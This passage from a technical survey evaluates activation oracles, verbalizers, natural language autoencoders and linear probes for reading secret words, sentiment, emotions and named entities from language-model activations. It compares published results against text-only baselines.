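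The clearest evidence comes from the model with shuffled facts. When the trained verbalizer read this model's activations, it gave the country the model had learned for 3 percent of people and the country stereotypically associated with the person's name for 94 percent. It had evidently recovered the name and inferred the nationality from it. A verbalizer could answer a question about gender in the same way, by recovering "Maria" and answering "female" regardless of what the target model had learned about her.

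Even a better verbalizer may have had little information to read. In a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on one activation was right only 25 percent of the time on average. A model that has just read "My name is Gravos Brixuna" probably doesn't retrieve his favourite board game.

Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point in their reply. They built their own shuffled version with 100 people and applied Activation Oracles to it. Any oracle training used activations only from the original models. For the models with public parameters, accuracy was about 5 percent without oracle training and 14 percent with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model, it was 35 percent. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes/no questions about the same facts, where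 guessing would get 50 percent right. Knowledge this brittle may not be robustly present in the activations.

This explains why the scores are low, but the 14 percent is still weak evidence of reading the model's state. Shuffling doesn't change how common each sport or food is, so an oracle that has learned to give short, common answers can get some right without reading the model's state. The yes/no results are more interesting because some oracles for Qwen and Llama outperformed the fine-tuned models they were reading.

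### One text, several answers

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence against the objection. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a short description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation accurate.

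The experiment used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had three copies fine-tuned for the secret-word task, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the word. The verbalizers had trained only on the original models. All three copies received the same prompts, which asked for the secret and contained none of the three words. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Reconstructing the text can't produce this difference, because the text was the same for every copy.

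This succeeded, whereas the fantasy version of PersonaQA failed completely. One likely reason is that the original model already represents the concept "moon", so fine-tuning can use a direction the verbalizer can already interpret. The word "Veloria" was never in the verbalizer's training data, so even a perfect reading of the direction for Veloria wouldn't supply it.

Karvonen and colleagues report a comparable result for gender. They used versions of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it. On prompts such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", the oracle named the right gender 97 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent when it read only the last ten tokens. The test covers the user's gender, not that of a person in the text. Each fine-tuned model also has only one correct answer, so many prompts provide only a few independent tests.

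### Oracles that restate nearby words

In these experiments, fine-tuning planted a single fact that can affect activations everywhere. Oracles do much worse with differences that arise in ordinary use. For *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave Qwen3-32B two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. For example, the complete version of one problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area. They chose 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations from the same phrase in both versions. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported something missing in 59 percent of the complete problems.

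In another experiment, the researchers asked the oracle why a reasoning model had written "Wait" and changed course. About 10 percent of its explanations were correct and specific. That fell to about 5 percent, or roughly 100 of 2,300, after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would change course for a different reason at the same words. In one case, they replaced an algebraic check of 17 × 23 with a check of the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed accordingly. But "units digit" appeared just before the tokens the oracle was reading, and every other correctly updated answer also repeated a nearby keyword.

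The oracle did detect a weak "pirate" direction that the researchers added to the model's activations, while another language model still classified the model's text as normal. Together with the secret-word results, this suggests that oracles can read more than the text when a difference is strong and familiar, but often rely on the text when it isn't.

An oracle can also answer from knowledge it shares with its target. When asked about Falun Gong or Tiananmen, the Qwen oracle sometimes revealed more censored information without activations than with them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, therefore recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks on which reconstructing the text can't help.

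Bauer and colleagues responded by changing the training questions. A language model splits a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. In their evaluation on one task about changes of course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read one activation and 2.10 when it read 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when reading the full text. A comparison that gives the oracle just one activation can therefore understate its ability.

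Even so, better access to activations doesn't always help. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could predict if a given edit to a prompt would change how Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-27B behaved. The agent saw the conversation and could also consult an oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, but none of the three improved its predictions. Some readings revealed a useful association, while others misled the agent. Predicting what causes a behaviour is harder than reading a label, so this result is weaker evidence about reading sentiment or tense than the experiment with the neutral phrases.

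### Reconstructing first and answering second

When a verbalizer gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps in a method called AVPO. An inverter turns the last token's activation into text without seeing any question. A second model, with fixed parameters, then answers the question from that text alone. If the text describes a negative review as praise, a reader can see that the inverter made the error.

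The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text $x$. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and each reconstruction $\hat{x}$ gets a reward

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = \lambda_g G(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda_d D(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda_a A(x,\hat{x}).$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well a model can use the reconstruction to answer questions about the gist and the details, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers. The weights sum to 1. Further training makes high-reward reconstructions more likely than low-reward ones. The texts include film reviews, emotional posts and news, with at most 64 tokens each. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for reading activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

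| Method | Gist | Detail | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| AVPO, before reward training | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 |
| AVPO with Qwen3-4B as inverter, after four rounds | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.624 |

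Some of the improvement may not hold under a different scorer, because Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Reward training also made the text more repetitive. In 37 percent of the outputs from the Qwen3-4B inverter, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. A bad reconstruction doesn't prove that the activation lacks the information, since the inverter may have failed to extract it.

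AVPO also provides a baseline for other verbalizers, because its second model has only the reconstructed text. The oracle scored lower than this baseline on these questions, so it could have reached its score by reconstructing the text, without reading the target model's own judgement.

### Cases where model and text diverge

Sentiment, named entities, tense and gender are visible in the text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction can solve many of their yes/no tasks when the oracle receives activations from the whole text, so they mostly use single activations. That makes reconstruction harder but doesn't rule it out. The training labels add to the problem because they describe the text. If the target model represents a positive review as negative, training still rewards the oracle for answering "positive".

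Ordinary test sets can't separate the two explanations, because the model's judgement and the text's label usually agree. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with probes that predict whether a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters will answer a question correctly. Over all questions, probes on the model's own activations did about as well as probes on another model's activations. The two models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions. On questions where only one model was right, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

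Oldfield, Im and colleagues report a similar pattern in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). They trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 on activations from the original conversation, 0.95 on activations from the same words in a different chat format, and 0.88 on activations from a paraphrase. The original activations helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour.

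Reviews that the target model misclassifies may not show where a sentiment answer comes from, because an oracle starts as a copy of its target and may make the same mistake from the reconstructed text. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers when both are given the text. Fine-tuning a small model can create such cases.

A researcher could fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-4B, mixing in ordinary chat data, so that one learns to treat deadpan reviews such as "It is certainly a film" as favourable and the other as unfavourable. The test uses new deadpan reviews on which the copies reliably disagree. Both copies read each review without being asked about sentiment, so that the activations don't simply reflect an answer the model is about to give. An oracle trained only on the original model then reads mid-depth activations from the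 same tokens in both copies.

If the oracle relies on the text, it gives the same answer for both copies and is right about exactly one of them, so it scores 50 percent. Suppose that on 200 reviews it gets both copies right 60 times, gets both wrong 10 times and gives the same answer for both 130 times. Its accuracy is only 62.5 percent, but the share of reviews with both copies right is 25 percentage points higher than the share with both wrong, with a margin of error of about 8 points. An oracle that only reconstructed the text would not produce that difference, because the text is identical in both copies.

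A null result would need a further check, because fine-tuning may have changed only the last layers, leaving nothing to find at mid-depth. The researcher can check this by training a probe on activations from both copies. If the probe can predict which verdict each copy will give on new reviews, including ordinary ones on which the copies agree, the information is there and the oracle failed to detect it. The researcher should also run AVPO on the same activations, in case the copy's verdict affects the reconstructed wording.

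The same design works for gender if the copies learn different facts about an invented person named Robin Hale and the prompt contains only the name. For tense, they could learn different readings of "They put the books on the shelf", which can be past or present. Named entities need a question on which the model's state and the text can differ, such as whether "Washington" refers to a person or a place. They can hardly differ on whether the word "London" occurs.

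## Sentiment

Film reviews with positive or negative labels are plentiful, so researchers can test sentiment probes on thousands of texts. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed every layer of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B). They used three collections of film reviews (SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB) and the Emotion dataset, whose labels are joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise.

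The study combined twelve classifiers, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, with six pooling methods. The table compares the best result from the last token with the best result overall. It converts the study's layer numbers, which start at 0, to depth.

| Dataset | Model | Last token: accuracy (%) | Depth (%) | Any pooling: accuracy (%) | Depth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
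| SST-2 | 1B | 93.5 | 56 | 94.5 | 69 |
| SST-2 | 3B | 95.2 | 50 | 95.9 | 21 |
| SST-2 | 8B | 95.3 | 47 | 96.1 | 13 |
| IMDB | 1B | 90.1 | 56 | 94.0 | 56 |
| IMDB | 3B | 91.8 | 50 | 95.2 | 18 |
| IMDB | 8B | 92.7 | 38 | 95.8 | 16 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 1B | 87.9 | 56 | 89.4 | 56 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3B | 89.5 | 50 | 90.9 | 14 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 8B | 91.8 | 47 | 92.0 | 31 and 47 (tie) |
| Emotion | 1B | 68.3 | 50 | 78.8 | 13 and 69 (tie) |
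| Emotion | 3B | 69.4 | 18 | 82.2 | 7 |
| Emotion | 8B | 68.9 | 16 | 86.9 | 3 |

Probes on the last token separate positive from negative reviews best at 38 to 56 percent depth, with accuracy around 90 percent. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent this kind of sentiment best. Their results with probes that pool all tokens fit that conclusion less well, because both larger models peak in the first third of their layers. However, the choice of layer matters little for these probes. On SST-2 and IMDB, the early layers classify at most three more test texts correctly than a middle layer does.

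Emotion scores peak in earlier layers, and the 8B model scores best at its first layer. The dataset may explain part of this. It comes from *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018), and its dataset page describes the labels as noisy and produced by distant supervision, meaning that an automatic rule assigned them. A probe hardly needs context if single words are enough to identify the emotion.

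Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, found a later plateau in the same 1B model. Probe accuracy at the last token rose until layer 10 of 16 on people's descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of 13 emotions. However, they asked the model for the emotion and kept only the texts it classified correctly, so their probe may have read the answer the model was about to give.

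### Weak points of the test data

Di Palma and colleagues list a training set and a test set for each dataset, but no validation set. Their final accuracies are the highest test scores from a search over layers, pooling methods and classifiers. For the 1B model, that search covers up to 16 × 6 × 12 = 1,152 combinations. Choosing the best combination by its test score makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high.

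The inflation is probably small for film reviews. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, chose their settings on validation data and reached 95.4 percent on SST-2 and 95.2 percent on IMDB with the same 3B model. These scores are within 0.6 points of the earlier ones, although the probes and data splits differ. Khan and colleagues also avoided the problem, by using only emotion labels to choose layers. Their probes on the full activation classified SST-2 with 89.1 percent accuracy at roughly 60 percent depth in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and 91.3 percent at roughly 50 percent depth in the 3B version.

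SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes draw on the same collection of film-review sentences, so agreement between them adds little evidence. SST-2 also leaves out the sentences that raters judged neutral, which makes it easier than classifying ordinary reviews. These datasets have been public for more than a decade, so the models may well have seen many of the texts, and perhaps some labels, in training.

Scores depend on which part of SST-2 a study uses. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly classified 91.0 percent of 600 validation texts but 81.7 percent of 600 texts from the training file, probably because the training file contains many phrases cut from longer sentences. The 0.5B model scored about 90 percent on both samples, so these phrases aren't harder for every model.

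### Probes that run while the model replies

Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes that classify a message from the activations a chat model computes while processing it. The probes return a label in the same pass that starts the reply, so a company that runs a chat model can classify each incoming message without sending it to a second model.

The lighter probe, an attention probe, takes a learned weighted average of the tokens within each layer and then combines the layer summaries the same way, so nobody has to pick a layer or token in advance. A heavier version uses small attention networks instead. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

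| Reader | Trained weights | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary scores for the first reply token | 0.1–0.8 million | 93.2 | 86.5 | 64.1 |
| Fixed pooling over tokens and layers | under 0.02 million | 92.3 | 94.1 | 69.2 |
| Learned weighted averages | 0.1 million | 94.4 | 95.1 | 84.6 |
| Small attention networks | 35 million | 95.4 | 95.2 | 87.7 |

Learning where to read makes little difference on film reviews but adds 15 to 18 points on emotions. In the SST-2 probe, no single layer dominated. Among correctly classified texts, the probe gave most weight to layers 17 to 28 for positive texts, and to the embeddings and the last layer for negative ones. Another probe might do as well using different layers.

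Probes add a modest delay. In a timing test with toxic-content probes and one-token replies, the chat model alone took 26 milliseconds per message. The light probe raised this to 31 milliseconds and the heavy one to 40. Running a separate 780-million-parameter classifier before the chat model took 88 milliseconds in total.

Di Palma and colleagues save time by deleting every layer above the one the probe reads. This cut the 3B model's time per SST-2 text from 18 to 5 milliseconds, but the shortened model can no longer write a reply.

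### Why probes beat prompts

In all three Llama models, probes classified texts more accurately than the model did when prompted. The table compares the best of three prompting methods with the best probe.

| Model | SST-2: prompt | SST-2: probe | IMDB: prompt | IMDB: probe | Emotion: prompt | Emotion: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 72.1 | 94.5 | 69.0 | 94.0 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
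| 3B | 91.5 | 95.9 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 46.5 | 82.2 |
| 8B | 93.4 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 56.1 | 86.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 14 percent over prompting, but no row of its results matches that figure. On film reviews, probes beat prompting by 20 to 25 points for the 1B model, 2 to 4 for the 3B model and 1 to 3 for the 8B model. Choosing the probe on the test set could account for a good part of the small gain for the 8B model.

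The gap between probes and prompts narrows with model size because the prompted answers improve. From 1B to 8B, the best prompt gains 21 points on SST-2, while the best probe gains less than two. However, the probes were trained on 6,000 to 8,530 labeled texts, while the prompts for film reviews contained at most two examples. The results therefore do not establish that the 1B model represents sentiment almost as well as the 8B model and only fails to use that information in its answers.

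The prompts were also awkward. They asked for "1" or "0" but explained the digits in a message attributed to the assistant. The "Chain-of-Thought" prompt told the model to reason privately and output only the digit, so it never wrote out any reasoning. With this prompt, the 1B model scored 50 percent on all three review datasets, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. The same prompt raised the 3B model's score on SST-2 from 77.6 to 91.5 percent, a gain as large as the one the abstract reports for probes over prompting.

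Khan and colleagues asked for the words "positive" or "negative" instead. Across four prompt wordings, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored between 85.8 and 89.4 percent on SST-2, compared with 89.1 percent for its probe. Its best prompt therefore did about as well as the probe, although the model is half the size of the smallest Llama. The 3B version scored between 79.2 and 87.8 percent when prompted, compared with 91.3 percent for its probe.

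Their next experiment helps explain the 3B model's gap. A model's preference between the two answers is the margin

$$M(x) = \log p(\text{“positive”} \mid x) - \log p(\text{“negative”} \mid x).$$

Normally the label is positive if $M(x)$ is above zero. Khan and colleagues instead fitted logistic regression to this one number on 14,186 labeled texts, which in effect moves the cutoff. Accuracy on 5,000 SST-2 texts rose from 81.0 to 91.3 percent without access to the middle layers. The 3B model already ranked the texts well but chose one label too often.

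A better cutoff doesn't always close the gap between the model's answers and a probe. With its cutoff moved, the 0.5B model scored 85.9 percent on 6,347 tweets, while a probe on the full activation scored 91.7 percent on the same tweets. The activation therefore contained usable information that the model's preference between the two words didn't reflect. Part of the difference may come from the probe learning how these annotators labeled tweets.

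For emotions, both explanations seem to play a part. With the 3B model, the best prompt scores 46.5 percent, a probe trained on the vocabulary scores gets 64.1, and the best probe trained on the activations gets 87.7. Training on labels therefore helps even when the probe uses only the output, especially if the labels follow an automatic rule that a prompt can't convey. Using the activations adds another 23.6 points. But last-token probes stay below 70 percent at every model size, which suggests that much of the evidence remains at the emotional words and never reaches the position where the model would start its answer. It would therefore be a stretch to say that the model is withholding knowledge.

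### Seven models and 28 emotions

Iyer and colleagues compared prompting and probing on Reddit comments, using seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The comments are labeled from a set of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"), which the researchers also grouped into four sentiment classes. The table gives macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

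| Model | 28 labels: prompt | 28 labels: probe | 4 classes: prompt | 4 classes: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.219 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.225 | 0.404 | 0.357 | 0.638 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.245 | 0.365 | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (next size up) | 0.289 | 0.401 | 0.409 | 0.654 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (next size up) | 0.242 | 0.378 | 0.351 | 0.642 |
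| Gemma-2-9B (next size up) | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.625 |

The probe scores hardly change with model size. The prompt scores again depend on how the researchers asked the question. Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 0.410 to 0.488 when they had it choose among all 28 emotions and then converted its answer to one of the four classes.

Iyer and colleagues also clustered the activations without labels. In every model, the activations separated most cleanly into two clusters, which largely matched positive and negative emotion. Used as a classifier, the clusters were 78 to 84 percent accurate, averaged over positive and negative comments. Training labels can't explain this result, but the prompt may explain part of it. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, clusters matched the four sentiment classes less than half as well when the model received the comment without a request to name its emotion.

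The finer emotions overlap, with two comments expressing different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, falling in the same cluster about twice as often as comments from different families. The clusters matched the 28 labels best at 76 to 94 percent depth, much deeper than the peaks on the Emotion dataset. Iyer and colleagues read the final position of a prompt that asks for the emotion, where late layers form the answer. The early peaks come from pooling over the text.

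### A single direction and the role of commas

Earlier work suggested that one direction in a model's activations captures much of sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of base models. They looked for a direction separating the activations at 30 positive adjectives from those at 30 negative ones, in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible". Five methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means, produced similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

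They then tested the direction on real film reviews. For pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment, they swapped only the part of the activation that lies along this direction. With the most effective of the five methods, the swap reversed Pythia-1.4B's answer in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction. Directions learned from the simple sentences usually transferred best near the middle of the model.

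Tigges and colleagues also found that the models store sentiment at punctuation marks. They selected reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy to 62 percent, and removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82 percent. Removing random directions changed the result by less than 1 percent. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have stored the sentiment of the preceding words there.

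The full stop after an opinion mattered more when irrelevant text separated the opinion from the point where the model used it. With no irrelevant text, changing the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing those at the preceding phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens added, it had 1.15 times the effect.

This may explain why the last token works better for short texts. In the Llama models, it scored within one point of the best pooling method on the single sentences of SST-2 but 3 to 4 points lower on IMDB. A longer review contains many commas and full stops, and each may summarise a different part.

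### Hard cases

Negation is the hard case with the most direct evidence. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples such as "You never fail" and followed the negated word through GPT-2 small. In the first layer, "fail" lay on the negative side of the sentiment direction. By layer 10 of 12, the negated word had switched sides in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. This is a reason to avoid the first few layers even when they score well on average, since errors on negation barely lower the score if the test set contains few negations.

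Studies of sarcasm mostly score a model's answers. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that prompts eleven large language models on six sarcasm datasets. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that models specialised in nuclear-industry texts struggled with sarcasm, while general models did better. Neither result shows whether a model's middle layers represent a sarcastic remark's literal praise or its intended complaint. Di Palma and colleagues suggest their method could extend to sarcasm but don't test this.

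One could test whether a probe detects more than word choice by placing the same sentence, such as "What a wonderful evening", after either a happy or a disastrous story. The probe would read only the activations of that sentence. A word-count classifier given the sentence alone would be right half the time, because the words are the same in both versions.

Mixed opinions are largely missing from the data. Iyer and colleagues removed the 7,102 comments with more than one emotion label, and Di Palma and colleagues used only short IMDB reviews. Results from ordinary text classifiers suggest that mixed texts are harder to classify. In *Automatically Classifying Emotions based on Text*, Koufakou, Garciga and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise emotions. It reached a macro F1 of 0.83 on Reddit comments with a single emotion, but only 0.54 on essays about news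 articles and 0.49 on survey responses about the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of these longer texts express several emotions, although the data are also more unbalanced. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot has no single correct label, so a probe would need to predict the sentiment towards each separately.

Classifiers transferred better from one kind of review to another. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews from SST-2 and applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon product reviews. For the 3B model, the cutoff learned on film reviews raised accuracy from 94.1 to 95.9 percent. Adding scores for eight emotions, read from the activations, made no clear difference for that model but raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from 92.1 to 93.6 percent. Removing the same emotion directions lowered both models' accuracy on tweets, which is evidence that the models use them. All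 these classifiers also received the model's own preference between the two answers, so a probe that relies on activations alone might transfer less well.

### Comparison with readers of the text

The strongest text-only baseline in Di Palma and colleagues' paper is DeBERTa, an older language model with 418 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same tasks. It scored 96.0 percent on SST-2, 95.3 on IMDB and 87.7 on Emotion, about the same as the best probes on the much larger 8B model. On Rotten Tomatoes it scored 86.7 percent, compared with 92.0 for the best probe.

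This comparison doesn't show how much single words contribute. Measuring that requires a word-count baseline, but Di Palma, Khan, Meyoyan and their co-authors compare their probes with prompts, fine-tuned models or random directions. Koufakou and colleagues provide the nearest substitute, which classifies Reddit comments by six emotions. Word-count classifiers were right 76 percent of the time and RoBERTa 83 percent. That 7-point difference is close to the 9-point lead of the emotion probe that Bollepally and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

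Even this comparison leaves out negation, an important part of sentiment. Koufakou and colleagues first removed common function words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so neither classifier could tell "not happy" from "happy". A fair baseline for SST-2 would keep the function words and also count word pairs.

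## Named entities

Named entity recognition requires a system to mark where each name in a text starts and ends, and to give each name a type, such as person, place or organisation. In "Two Washington Post reporters met Jordan Lee.", the system should mark "Washington Post" as an organisation and "Jordan Lee" as a person. Karvonen and colleagues include the name in their oracle questions, as in "Does this text mention London?", so an oracle could do well on them without being able to find names on its own.

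### Asking about a given name

A program that searches a text for the string "London" would answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so they don't require knowledge of what London is. An oracle can't search the text, but it only needs to detect a trace of one known word in the activation. Sometimes it needs even less, because the "no" questions use a randomly chosen wrong name. If a report on a British protest is paired with the question "Does this text mention Baghdad?", an activation that encodes only the topic is enough to answer it.

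The position of the activation also matters, because most of the training questions use a single activation from near the end of the text. In the example "Thousands of protesters have marched through London", the name comes last. An activation at "London" may still contain much of that token's embedding, so the oracle may just be recognising the word. An activation at "marched" comes before the model has processed the name, so the oracle can only guess it.

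*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the next size up, scored between 80 and 99 percent on the tasks it was trained on. The 35B oracle described earlier scored 92.3 percent on names. A text search would score close to 100 percent, so this simplest text-only baseline probably beats both oracles. A harder test would be to ask whether a text about Jordan Lee mentions the country Jordan, since a search for "Jordan" gets that wrong.

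### Scoring the full task

In full recognition, a predicted name usually counts as correct only if both boundaries and the type are right. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted names that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of real names that the system finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a text has ten names and a system returns eight, six of them correct, precision is 75 percent, recall is 60 percent and F1 is 67 percent. A name returned with one wrong boundary lowers both precision and recall, because it counts as a false detection and a missed name.

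The two most common test collections in this work are CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes. The English part of CoNLL-2003 has 1,393 Reuters news articles labelled with four entity types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. OntoNotes has finer types, including events and works of art, and scores on it are lower.

### Reading names with EMBER

*Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* (Popovič and Färber, 2024) introduced EMBER, which reads named entities from a language model without changing the model. EMBER trains two small neural networks, one for entity types and one for entity boundaries.

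The type network receives each token's activation at one layer. It predicts whether the token starts a name, continues one or is outside any name, and it predicts the name's type.

The boundary network uses the attention weights between tokens. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads across its layers, and each computes its own weights, so the network gets 672 numbers for each pair of tokens. To decide whether a span is a complete name, it uses the attention from the token just after the span back to the span's first token. Waiting for that extra token helps because it can show whether "New York" is the whole name or the start of "New York Film Festival".

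EMBER then labels the whole span with the type predicted at its last token, which has the most context before it. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Model | Attention heads | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small (0.1B) | 144 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 84.6 | 79.1 |
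| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-J 6B (next size up) | 448 | 83.7 | 76.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (next size up) | 1,024 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuned taggers | | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Model size alone explains little of the difference in scores. The two smaller Pythia models have the same number of attention heads and score almost the same. The same is true of the two larger ones. Popovič and Färber conclude that the number of heads matters more than the width of the activations. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.2-3B has the best CoNLL-2003 score with about half as many heads as GPT-2 XL.

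Most errors come from finding names, not classifying them. When the researchers supplied the correct boundaries, the activation at a name's last token was enough to identify its type with an F1 of 94 to 96 percent on CoNLL-2003 and 92 to 93 percent on OntoNotes. The best layer for identifying types on CoNLL-2003 was 43 to 75 percent of the way through the model. EMBER misses more names than it falsely reports. With Llama-3.2-3B, its precision was 90 percent and its recall 82 percent, partly because it reports a name only when both networks detect one.

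The gap to the fine-tuned taggers is 9 points on CoNLL-2003 and 13 on OntoNotes. Fine-tuning a small model itself can close most of this gap. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports F1 scores of 93.5 and 91.0 for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 91.7 and 89.2 for a BERT-based tagger. The Llama model writes out the names after reading the text, so it can use the whole sentence.

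EMBER's main advantage is speed. Using it to label names as GPT-2 XL generated text slowed the model by only 1 percent, compared with 44 percent for running a separate tagger after every token. However, when Popovič and Färber trained EMBER on human-written text and applied it to text from GPT-2 XL, recall fell from 79 to 65 percent. Retraining the boundary network on generated text raised recall to 72 percent. Attention therefore seems to behave differently when a model continues its own text, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor replies with a probe trained on ordinary documents.

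### Finding mentions without types

In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) separate finding names from classifying them by type. ToMMeR is a probe with 274,000 parameters that reads Llama-3.2-1B at around 40 percent depth. It scores how likely each pair of tokens is to belong to the same mention, then combines the scores inside a candidate span with evidence from the span's last token and the token after it. Morand and colleagues trained the probe on labels from GPT-3.5 and, in a second stage, added mentions that the probe itself had found.

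ToMMeR found 93 percent of the labelled names in 13 test collections it had not been trained on. Only 23 percent of its predictions matched a label, but this understates its accuracy because it also marks general terms such as "philosopher" and names inside longer names, which most of these collections leave unlabelled. GPT-4.1-mini accepted about 92 percent of a sample of predictions as real entities, and a correction based on human judgments lowered the estimate to 89 percent.

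That estimate depends on a very broad definition of "entity". The human judges and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 87 percent of spans, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.36. ToMMeR is better suited to proposing candidates than to producing a final list of names. It also performs poorly under other labelling rules, with 42 percent recall on ACE 2005, which includes pronouns and counts "the" as part of "the president".

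To identify entity types as well, Morand and colleagues adapted the detector to each collection and added a classifier that takes the first and last token of each candidate as input. They used the same method on bidirectional models, so their comparison is fairer than the one between EMBER and fully fine-tuned taggers. They left the parameters of all the language models unchanged.

| Model | Reads in both directions | CoNLL-2003 F1 (%) | OntoNotes F1 (%) |
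| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | no | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (next size up) | no | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| BERT-base | yes | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | yes | 87.3 | 85.4 |

RoBERTa-base has only 125 million parameters, yet it does slightly better than Llama-3.2-3B on CoNLL-2003 and clearly better on OntoNotes. For this task, access to the words to the right of a token seems to help more than a much larger model size.

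Probes can detect mentions from very early layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe was close to its best score after the first layer, stayed there through the middle layers and did worse at the last one. Reading from the middle layers therefore helps little with locating names, but EMBER's results suggest that middle or later layers are better for identifying their types.

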